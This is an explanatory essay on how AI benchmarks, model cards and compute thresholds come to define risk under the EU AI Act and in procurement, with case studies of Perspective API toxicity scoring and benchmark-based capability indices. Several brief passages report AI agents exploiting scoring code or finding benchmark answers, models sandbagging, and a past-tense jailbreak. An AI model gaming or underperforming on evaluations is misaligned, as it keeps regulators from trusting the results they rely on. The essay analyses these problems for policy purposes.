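# How AI benchmarks, evaluations and model cards come to define AI risk in regulation and procurement

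## What does it mean for a test to stand in for risk?

Governments regulate AI systems, and public bodies buy them, largely on the basis of tests and the documents that report them. Nobody can observe in advance the harm a system will do once a hospital or tax office starts using it, so officials rely on evidence they can observe, such as a score on a standard set of questions or a developer's report that a model failed to break into a computer network. Such evidence is a proxy, something measurable that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to measure.

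Using a test as a proxy is common. Examiners, for example, license drivers on the basis of a short road test. Legislation on AI now uses proxies too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, in which standard tests have a part, including the provision that singles out the most capable general-purpose models for extra duties.

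### Risk, harm and hazard

*Article 3*, the EU legal text on the European Commission's website, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, uses the same two factors. It defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A ransomware attack that locks a hospital's files is a hazard, and the risk from it depends on how often such attacks succeed and what then happens to patients.

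Legal requirements in the EU increase with the estimated risk. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, lists spam filters and customer service chatbots among the applications that face few rules or none. But the probability part of the definition depends heavily on how many people use the system, what they ask of it, and whether anyone checks the answer. The same language model poses a different risk when it suggests drug doses than when it drafts birthday greetings, and a test of the model on its own does not capture that difference.

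### The tests and the documents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MNIST, a famous early one, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, and a model's score is the share of digits it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the benchmark as essentially solved. Researchers have since built benchmarks for truthfulness, toxic language and how easily users can talk a model out of its safety rules.

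A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which security trainers also set for human students, the tester hides a piece of information in a vulnerable computer system and the model has to break in and find it. Bengio and colleagues also describe the uplift study, which measures the model's contribution by comparing how well people do a task with its help and how well others do it with, say, an ordinary internet connection.

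Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or automated systems search for ways to make a system misbehave. Researchers attacking models in a similar way found that a harmful request could get past safety training if the user simply put it in the past tense. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with little access or few resources often miss faults.

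A model card is a document, usually written by the developer, that describes a model, its tests and its known risks. A system card does the same for the product built around the model. OpenAI published a system card for its o1 model in December 2024. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the completeness of 20 evaluation reports, including that one.

### What the first model cards were for

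Model cards originally had a more modest purpose than risk assessment. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained model. They worried that people were using models for purposes to which the models were badly suited. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the documentation for such models, where it existed, gave buyers little information.

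"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to state what a model was and was not for. It also asked for separate results by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. There was a precedent in car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female proportions only after studies of real side-on collisions had shown that serious head injuries were more common among women than among men.

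"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards. The first, for a smile detector, listed light intended uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, and ruled out reading people's emotions. Its results by group showed that the detector was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled someone from another group as smiling. The second card, for a tool that rates how toxic a comment is, recorded that the first version did poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version did better. It also listed fully automated moderation as a use to avoid.

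In both cases the card informs a person who still has to decide. Mitchell and colleagues called cards "one transparency tool among many", alongside outside audits and adversarial testing. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, because a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Their template has nine sections, from basic model details to caveats. As *EvalCards* (2025) points out, it has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments, which regulators now look for in cards derived from it.

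### From a harm to a legal duty

Several steps connect the harm that worries a government to the duty it imposes, and each step relies on an assumption. The table shows these steps for an invented case in which a government fears attacks on hospitals.

| Link | In the invented case | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to hazard | Patients die because the hospital's computers are down; the hazard is a ransom attack | The hazards on the government's list are the ones that lead to the harm |
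| Hazard to capability | Attackers need skill at exploiting software flaws, and a model might supply it | Skill is what attackers lack, and the model would in practice provide it |
| Capability to test task | Testers set the model 40 capture-the-flag exercises | The exercises call on the same skill as an attack on a real hospital |
| Test task to score | The model solves 26 of the 40, or 65% | The scoring counts genuine successes, and the model did its best |
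| Score to threshold | Officials draw the line at 60% | Around 60% the danger becomes too great to leave alone |
| Threshold to legal duty | The developer must block hacking requests before release | Blocking reduces attacks, and the released model behaves like the one in the test |

People who design a rule work down this table, but an official interpreting a score works up it, from 65% to a conclusion about patients. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that even the smallest step up requires assumptions. Expecting a similar score on more items of the same kind normally requires test items that played no part in training, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Their general formula is M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, A is the set of added assumptions, and I is the inference. Any broader conclusion requires more assumptions.

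Some of the assumptions fail in well-known ways. Many benchmarks have poor construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure) because models can use shortcuts to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions. In office work, according to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), scorers often check only part of the product, such as whether a script runs but not what state it leaves the system in. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) that reached correct outputs by finding the benchmark's answers or exploiting the scoring code, so their scores overstated what they could do. Scores can also understate ability, as in some experiments where models performed below their real level, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

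The hazard is a long way from the capability too. A demonstration that a system can complete a task reveals little by itself about when the system will attempt it or whether its deployment leaves room for the consequences, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes in separating ability from propensity. Exposure matters as well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes, as a rough guide to orders of magnitude, the formula

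expected harm = B × C × S

in which B is the failure rate on the benchmark, C is the prevalence of the relevant situation in real use and S is the severity of each harm. Suppose model X fails 1% of the test items and model Y fails 10%, but users bring the dangerous kind of request to X twenty times as often. With equal severity, X does twice the expected harm of Y while looking ten times safer on the benchmark. Benchmarks generally supply only B. How to get from there to real-world harm is still on the list of unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

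Officials or developers have to choose the 60% threshold, because no test result can show how much danger a society should accept. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating developers' choices about acceptable risk before a release.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even good evidence for every link would not be enough, because the studies may not combine into one argument. His main case is legal research. One study might test a language model on its own, using questions that come with the relevant text, while a law firm separately studies memos that its lawyers have already corrected. Both studies can be sound and concern "legal work", yet neither supplies a premise for the other. He also recalls that vendors advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that a system presents as fact) based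 on how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Developers hold the test results and hospitals see the patients, so no single party sees the whole chain from test to patient. It is therefore important for testers to write down their assumptions. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, and only 12 addressed assumptions.

### Evidence about risk, or the definition of it

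A score that is only weakly linked to risk can still be useful if people recognize its limits. In evidential use, officials treat a test result as one piece of information about risk, which other information can outweigh. In defining use, they treat it as settling, for legal or contractual purposes, whether a risk exists or whether someone has dealt with it.

An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that safe systems pass a test 95% of the time while unsafe ones pass it 60% of the time.

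| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Safe | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| All | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The chance that a system is unsafe, given that it has passed, is the number of unsafe passes divided by all passes:

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 0.136

So a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 14%. That is useful information, but a rule that equates passing with safety treats all 880 systems that passed as having zero risk, including the 120 unsafe ones.

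The gap widens when new information arrives. Suppose a hospital reports a near miss with a system that passed, and such near misses are five times as common with unsafe systems as with safe ones. An official who treats the pass as evidence multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe, 120 to 760, by five and gets 600 to 760, or a 44% chance. Under the defining rule, the report changes nothing because the system still passed. The chance that a passing system is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe systems are in the market. If half of all systems were unsafe, a system that passed the same test would have about a 39% chance of being unsafe.

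A regulator has to say yes or no in the end, whatever the percentage, but she can approve a system and still use the test as evidence. She can let all 880 systems onto the market knowing that about one in seven is unsafe, and for that reason keep her inspectors at work and her power to withdraw approval. Lawyers also have an intermediate device, the presumption, under which the law treats one fact (safety) as established once someone shows another (a pass), unless somebody proves otherwise. How much room a presumption leaves for other evidence depends on who can bring that proof. In real cases, the regulator also has to estimate the 20%, the 95% and the 60%, which is hard to do from test results alone.

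### Direct assessment

The information that could correct a test comes mostly from direct assessment, which means examining a system where people use it and the outcomes it produces there. In more than 300,000 real medical interactions described by Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that benchmarking can establish how often a system gives the most accurate answer, while programme evaluation, the kind of study social scientists make of public policies, can establish whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. Limited-scale trials fall between the two. The EU AI Act has a legal category for temporary testing "in real-world conditions". In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann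 (2026) call for trials of AI's effects on mental health, rolled out cautiously and gradually, as in a clinical trial.

Direct assessment of risk is slow and exposes people to the system during the assessment. It also works only when there are events to count. Researchers can study unsafe medical answers in the hundreds of thousands of conversations that take place anyway, but they would not wait for biological attacks to learn whether a model had helped the attackers. For harms of that kind, a capability evaluation or an uplift study may be the best measurement available in time.

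## By what steps does a measure become the definition of a risk?

An official who relies on a capability evaluation because nothing better will arrive in time is still using it as evidence. The evaluation tends to become the definition of the risk later, in stages. People usually have a sensible reason for each stage, so this may happen without anyone ever deciding that it should.

The process begins with a harm that nobody can observe in advance. Officials and researchers adopt an existing test, often one that a developer built for its own purposes. A reporting format, such as a leaderboard or the results table of a model card, fixes the test's categories, and a blank row starts to look like a failure. Then a rule cites the score or the format. Money and expertise move to whatever the test measures, and harms that have no test drop out of discussion. The order can vary, and some measures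 shape a whole industry before any rule mentions them.

Toxic language went through most of this process in under ten years. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses it as an example of how people come to mistake benchmark scores for "ground truths" about the world.

### How toxicity became a score

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free online service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and trained the system on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The same year, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and platforms needed something faster than human moderators. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put Perspective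 API's peak load at 500 million requests a day.

Language models raised a related worry, that they can write abuse nobody asked for. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test for this, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test receives the first half and writes 25 endings. Perspective scores the endings, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. The researchers also had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score in the same study, far too much for human readers, and Perspective was available.

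GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, gave at least one toxic ending in 25 attempts to half of the harmless prompts. That figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk and the endings were independent, a 2.7% chance of a toxic ending per attempt would produce it, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.50.

Gehman and colleagues reported weaknesses in their scorer, Perspective. When three of them rated 100 texts written by GPT-2, an earlier model, Perspective matched their judgement 80% of the time, compared with 88% for texts written by people. They also warned that such detectors overrate toxicity in African American English and in sentences such as "I'm a gay man". At this stage, they used the score as evidence and reported its caveats.

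Perspective's score is an indirect measure of harm. It predicts how raters would label a text, the raters were guessing whether readers would leave, and leaving was a proxy for harm. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let raters label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, although Jigsaw's published definition also required it to be likely to drive people away. Toxic posts do not reliably drive people away. In one experiment, removing them from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there.

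Other developers copied the set-up. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, reports toxicity using the same prompts and scorer, following two earlier papers. HELM, a public leaderboard run from Stanford University, ranked 37 models in much the same way. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter training data. Anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same scorer, so each new paper gave the next author another reason to use it. Branford and Kraft call the result "the presumed and accepted standard" for classifying toxicity.

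The standard kept changing because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, sometimes without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. Although the text was the same, the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

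No law appears to name RealToxicityPrompts or Perspective. Toxicity scores came closest to the law through COMPL-AI, an unofficial project that matches duties in the EU AI Act to benchmarks. The Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) checks this partly by averaging the toxicity of the sentences in the data. It scores toxicity with Detoxify, an open program trained on material from Jigsaw's public competitions, so the scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of texts in African American English, so a developer could improve the average by deleting those texts, which would make the data less representative. COMPL-AI also checks the sentiment around words for particular groups, but this would not necessarily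 catch the deletion. Its makers state that COMPL-AI has no legal force, but a European Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*, welcomed it as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

Meanwhile, engineers and researchers had come to rely on Perspective scores. Google and DeepMind reported removing text that Perspective flagged from their training data. Researchers trained methods for reducing toxicity on Perspective's labels, then used Perspective to test whether the methods worked. Because Perspective flags African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, filtering removes a disproportionate amount of this text, and the resulting models are worse at understanding the communities concerned. Testing the finished model with Perspective does not reveal this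 loss, because a model that shares Perspective's errors scores well.

Perspective largely misses hateful remarks that contain no rude words, and it scores each text without information about who wrote it or to whom. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer that worked hard to reduce abuse in Hindi would have gained little on a leaderboard that used these scores.

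Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools. They also note that in real-world tests it detected hate speech better than academic models, though it still did badly in absolute terms. They base their account of a self-reinforcing loop on a literature search and qualitative evidence, and did not measure the loop's size. Kraft co-wrote both papers, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

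Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not directly help users move to another tool. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, uses a language model as the judge because Perspective could change between versions. A judge model accessed through a company's interface can change too, and Hartmann and colleagues want researchers who use one to disclose its settings and instructions.

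### Six routes into law

Lawmakers and public buyers have adopted other measures by at least six routes. These routes differ mainly in what happens when someone presents evidence that contradicts the measure.

| Route | Example | What contrary evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition | California's 2025 law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Nothing, unless the legislature changes the number |
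| Presumption | Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Safe harbour through a code or standard | Developers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved EU code of practice to show that they comply | A regulator can look further, but the developer starts from a strong position |
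| Delegation to the developer's own thresholds | The California law makes large developers publish and follow a frontier safety framework with thresholds they choose | The developer decides whether to revise the threshold |
| Mandatory disclosure | The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their evaluation results | The authority that reads the document can weigh it as it sees fit |
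| Contract condition | A US federal agency asks a vendor for a model card before it buys a language model | The buyer can ask for more or refuse to buy |

The amount of computing used in training appears twice in the table, as a definition in California law and as a presumption in EU law. The two laws therefore treat a developer with an unusually harmless large model quite differently, although they use the same measure. Routes can also combine. In the California law, a fixed number determines which models the law covers, and the developer's own thresholds determine much of what follows.

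Regulators will also help develop some of the benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives this role to two bodies, a board of national representatives and a panel of scientific experts.

### Why people accept the number

Four older works on numbers and public life suggest why tests gain this much authority. None of them is about AI, so their explanations still need evidence from AI.

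In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules largely because their position is weak. The US Army Corps of Engineers formalised its cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its decisions. French state engineers, who enjoyed more deference, also calculated but left more room for their own judgement. A new AI regulator facing companies with more engineers and better lawyers is in a similar position to the Corps, and can defend a score from a published test more easily than an inspector's opinion.

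In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling an activity instead of the activity itself. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. A safety report that lists a company's evaluations can work the same way, because a reader can confirm that the tests took place without learning much about how the system affects people.

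The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens wrote "Commensuration as a Social Process" (1998) about turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. This makes comparison easy, but it removes differences in kind and makes it easier to ignore whatever has no place on the scale. Perspective returns six attributes, including threat and insult, but later researchers generally kept only the overall toxicity score, which reduces the difference between a death threat and a swear word between friends to a difference in score.

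Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) is about a measure that changed what it described. When the Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options appeared in 1973, it fitted market prices rather poorly. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula and to trade on the differences between those and market prices, which moved closer to the formula. After the 1987 crash, market prices moved away from it again. Eriksson and colleagues report that critics now call AI benchmarks "performative" in a similar sense, because benchmarks influence how developers train and adjust their models.

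### Calling a test a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, ask who gains authority from this process. A technical standard, in the usual sense, is an agreed way of doing something, accepted because experts and the people it affects have debated it and reached a consensus. In other industries, evaluations check whether a product meets such a standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluations came first and took the standard's place, although companies often release them on their own and there is little agreement about which test suits which purpose.

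Calling these tests standards lends them the reputation of the older procedure. A company that publishes tests for child safety or election misinformation also starts to look like an authority on children or elections, which makes self-regulation by that company seem reasonable. Governments have adopted the vocabulary too. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, the American and British institutes relied mainly on benchmarks that were already standard in the industry when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

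Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on statements by companies and governments, which can be read in more than one way. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars. They argue that this rhetoric helps delay regulation, but it was also a fair description, and legislators could take it as a reason not to write weak tests into law. Abdu and Jacobs concede that industry has often dominated the making of real standards, so copying that process would not be enough. They want agreed standards to come before the evaluations, and specialists in the harm and the people affected by it to have a say in both.

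### What "define" can mean

The claim that tests define risk can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Saying that a measure defines a risk may mean only that tests direct attention. To show this, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and official reports before and after a test appears, and estimate how much notice the untested harms would otherwise have received. For toxicity, researchers have counted papers but have not made this comparison. COMPL-AI shows the problem more directly. It has no benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results), because Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure either. They mention the gaps and call for research, but someone who sees only the scores will not learn of them. Lawmakers need not start from the available tests. The Knight First Amendment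 Institute essay cites American guidance to federal agencies that starts from particular uses of AI, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks from the way people use their services.

The claim may instead mean that tests settle a system's legal status. Much of the evidence for this is in the text of the law. If a regulator can do nothing about a system that passes the test but still looks dangerous, the test defines the risk for legal purposes. Enforcement records also matter, because officials may have the power to look beyond the score and never use it. By this criterion, toxicity scores have not defined any risk.

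The remaining possibility is that tests change the systems developers build. Showing this requires comparing otherwise similar systems built with and without the test in view, much as MacKenzie compared option prices before and after traders adopted the formula. Gehman and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind. Training GPT-2 further on text that Perspective rated non-toxic cut the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output from 48% to 23%. Together with Google's and DeepMind's reports of filtering, this is good evidence that Perspective affected real models without having any legal standing, although the size of the effect is unknown.

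Defenders of tests have a good reply: a rule needs an operational definition, one that includes a way of checking whether it applies. Police would struggle to enforce a law that merely prohibited being too drunk to drive, and they would probably enforce it unfairly. A blood-alcohol limit applies equally to all drivers and lets them know in advance what is prohibited. Vague duties need a measure too. Guldimann and colleagues point to the AI Act's demand for "appropriate traceability and explainability", which leaves open how much is appropriate, so somebody will have to supply the measure, and it may well be the company.

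This reply defeats any objection to defining use as such, but the blood-alcohol limit has support that AI tests mostly lack. Researchers used crash data to work out how the danger rises with alcohol, and in many countries police can still prosecute a driver who is under the limit but plainly unfit. The unit of measurement also stays the same from year to year, whereas Perspective's changed. Suppose a law had allowed at most 10% of a model's endings to be toxic. On HELM's published scores, OpenAI's text-curie-001 had 10.7% and would have failed. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same endings in April 2023, the figure was 9.0%, so the model would have passed although neither it nor the law had changed. From January 2027 nobody would be able to apply the law.

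## How does the EU AI Act decide which models carry systemic risk?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (ten million billion billion). Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A company cannot lower this total after the model is trained.

The classification matters because it adds substantially to a developer's duties. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German technology site Digital Magazin, describes the duties for other general-purpose models as documentation and respect for copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess the risks, carry out red-teaming, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

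### From computing to capability to risk

The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, covers risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

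The first route into the systemic-risk class under Article 51 is to have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks" (European Commission, *Article 51*, version of 27 July 2026). The presumption at 10²⁵ operations is part of this route. The article also requires the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, through delegated acts, which can amend technical details without a full new law.

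The Act presumes only that a model above the computing threshold has high-impact capabilities. Article 51 then automatically puts every model with such capabilities in the systemic-risk class, whether or not anyone can describe the harm it might do. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

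The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The first criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, and the kinds of input and output. The annex also lists benchmarks and the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

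According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. (A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but does not itself impose duties.) The same recital is fairly cautious, calling computing "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describing 10²⁵ as an initial threshold, although classification now depends mostly on that number.

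### A definition that moves

The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the class of models with systemic risk changes whenever a better model appears. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" because they push the state of the art and may bring new risks. Legislators defined the class this way because they could not list in 2023 what the best models of 2027 would be able to do, and a fixed list would have gone out of date.

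A model that can guide an inexperienced person through making a pathogen can still do so after better models come out, even if its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. The Commission says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that other people build around a model. But it has to designate such models one at a time.

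The Act's compute threshold has not changed. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be 64 times smaller than the largest run three years later, and would cover many models that are far from the most advanced. Better training methods let developers reach the frontier with less compute, so a fixed threshold can also miss important models at the same time.

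### How good a proxy is computing?

Training compute has practical advantages over a test score. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so the regulator can learn about a model before anyone uses it. It also does not depend on how a tester words the questions, and a model cannot lower it by answering badly.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes the link between training computation and performance as a solid empirical trend, though not a strict law. The paper adds that performance also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations leaves out. It proposes a measure based on benchmark scores instead, and the scores collected for it show how misleading training computation can be.

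A common rule of thumb for language models puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This matches the estimate that Digital Magazin attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time. The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total.

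Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on all four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues ran. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.1% and Llama 35.9%. The Act would presume high-impact capabilities only in the weaker model. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation that Recital 111 counts, such as generating synthetic training data, but DeepSeek-V3's total would have to triple to reach the threshold.

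If a model that carries no systemic risk exceeds the threshold, its developer has to argue against the presumption or comply with duties it may not need, while the developer of a risky model below the threshold escapes those duties until the Commission notices. That is a reason to set the threshold low and use it mainly to flag models, with some other measure to settle the doubtful cases.

### An index made of benchmarks

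Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing each model on a set of existing benchmarks and combining the results into one score. A model that scores as high as a chosen reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities. They wrote the proposal for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 in a collection of six outside studies.

Their basket has six benchmarks. As a worked example, they ran the first four on 33 models, and the table gives the best score from any of those models.

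| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score | Room left in 2025, according to Hobbhahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic questions with ten options each | 81.3% | Possibly little |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 71.7% | Clearly some, in February |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest of five grades of mathematics problems | 95.2% | Apparently some, in February |
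| HumanEval | Write short programs | 97.0% | Plausibly none by May |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 tasks) | Fix faults in real software | Not in the example | No view given |
| MLE-Bench (short version) | Carry out machine-learning engineering | Not in the example | No view given |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. The regulator starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It subtracts the average from each column and divides by the column's spread, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores vary more. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret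 it as general capability. For a new model with scores xᵢ, the calculation is

Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where mᵢ is the average on benchmark i, sᵢ the spread and pᵢ the weight that the method has found. With the four benchmarks and 33 models, this simplifies to

Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

where a, b, c and d are the model's results, as fractions of 1, on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

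OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks. The formula gives it a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights, which becomes the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the Act's computing threshold but ranks thirteenth, with 0.52.

Choosing the reference model is a political decision, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority. They call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the reference were o1-preview, the early version of o1 in their table, only two of the nine models would remain.

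They also try to limit the cost of testing. In their example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest must score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before they take the expensive software tasks. Every six months, the regulator would replace benchmarks that no longer distinguish the best models, and would update the threshold and the testing instructions. These updates would let the index keep pace with the Act's definition as the most advanced models improve, which the 10²⁵ compute threshold does not do.

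A developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training a model on the test items to raise or lower its score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose cheating. The regulator could keep some test items secret. It would also prescribe how to run each test, and if it got a substantially better result with the same method, its own result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also argue that a poor score would damage the developer's reputation, since customers look at the same benchmarks. But reputation is a weak deterrent near the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 in the example. If it had scored 41% on GPQA-diamond instead of 44.9%, it would have fallen below GPT-4o, and few customers would have cared about the difference.

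### What happens when one benchmark changes

Even if no one cheats, the choice of benchmarks can change a model's legal position. For example, two hypothetical baskets of three benchmarks could both contain MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, with MATH-level-5 as the third benchmark in one and HumanEval in the other. The scores are real and come from the example. Each benchmark has equal weight, which is close to what a simplified version of the proposal would use, and GPT-4o's average is the threshold.

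| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Average with MATH-level-5 | Average with HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (threshold) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 55.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 58.9 | 66.2 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 55.7 | 66.1 |

Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large both exceed the threshold and would take on the stricter duties if the mathematics benchmark is used, but neither would if the programming benchmark is used. Neither subject is obviously a better sign of danger than the other.

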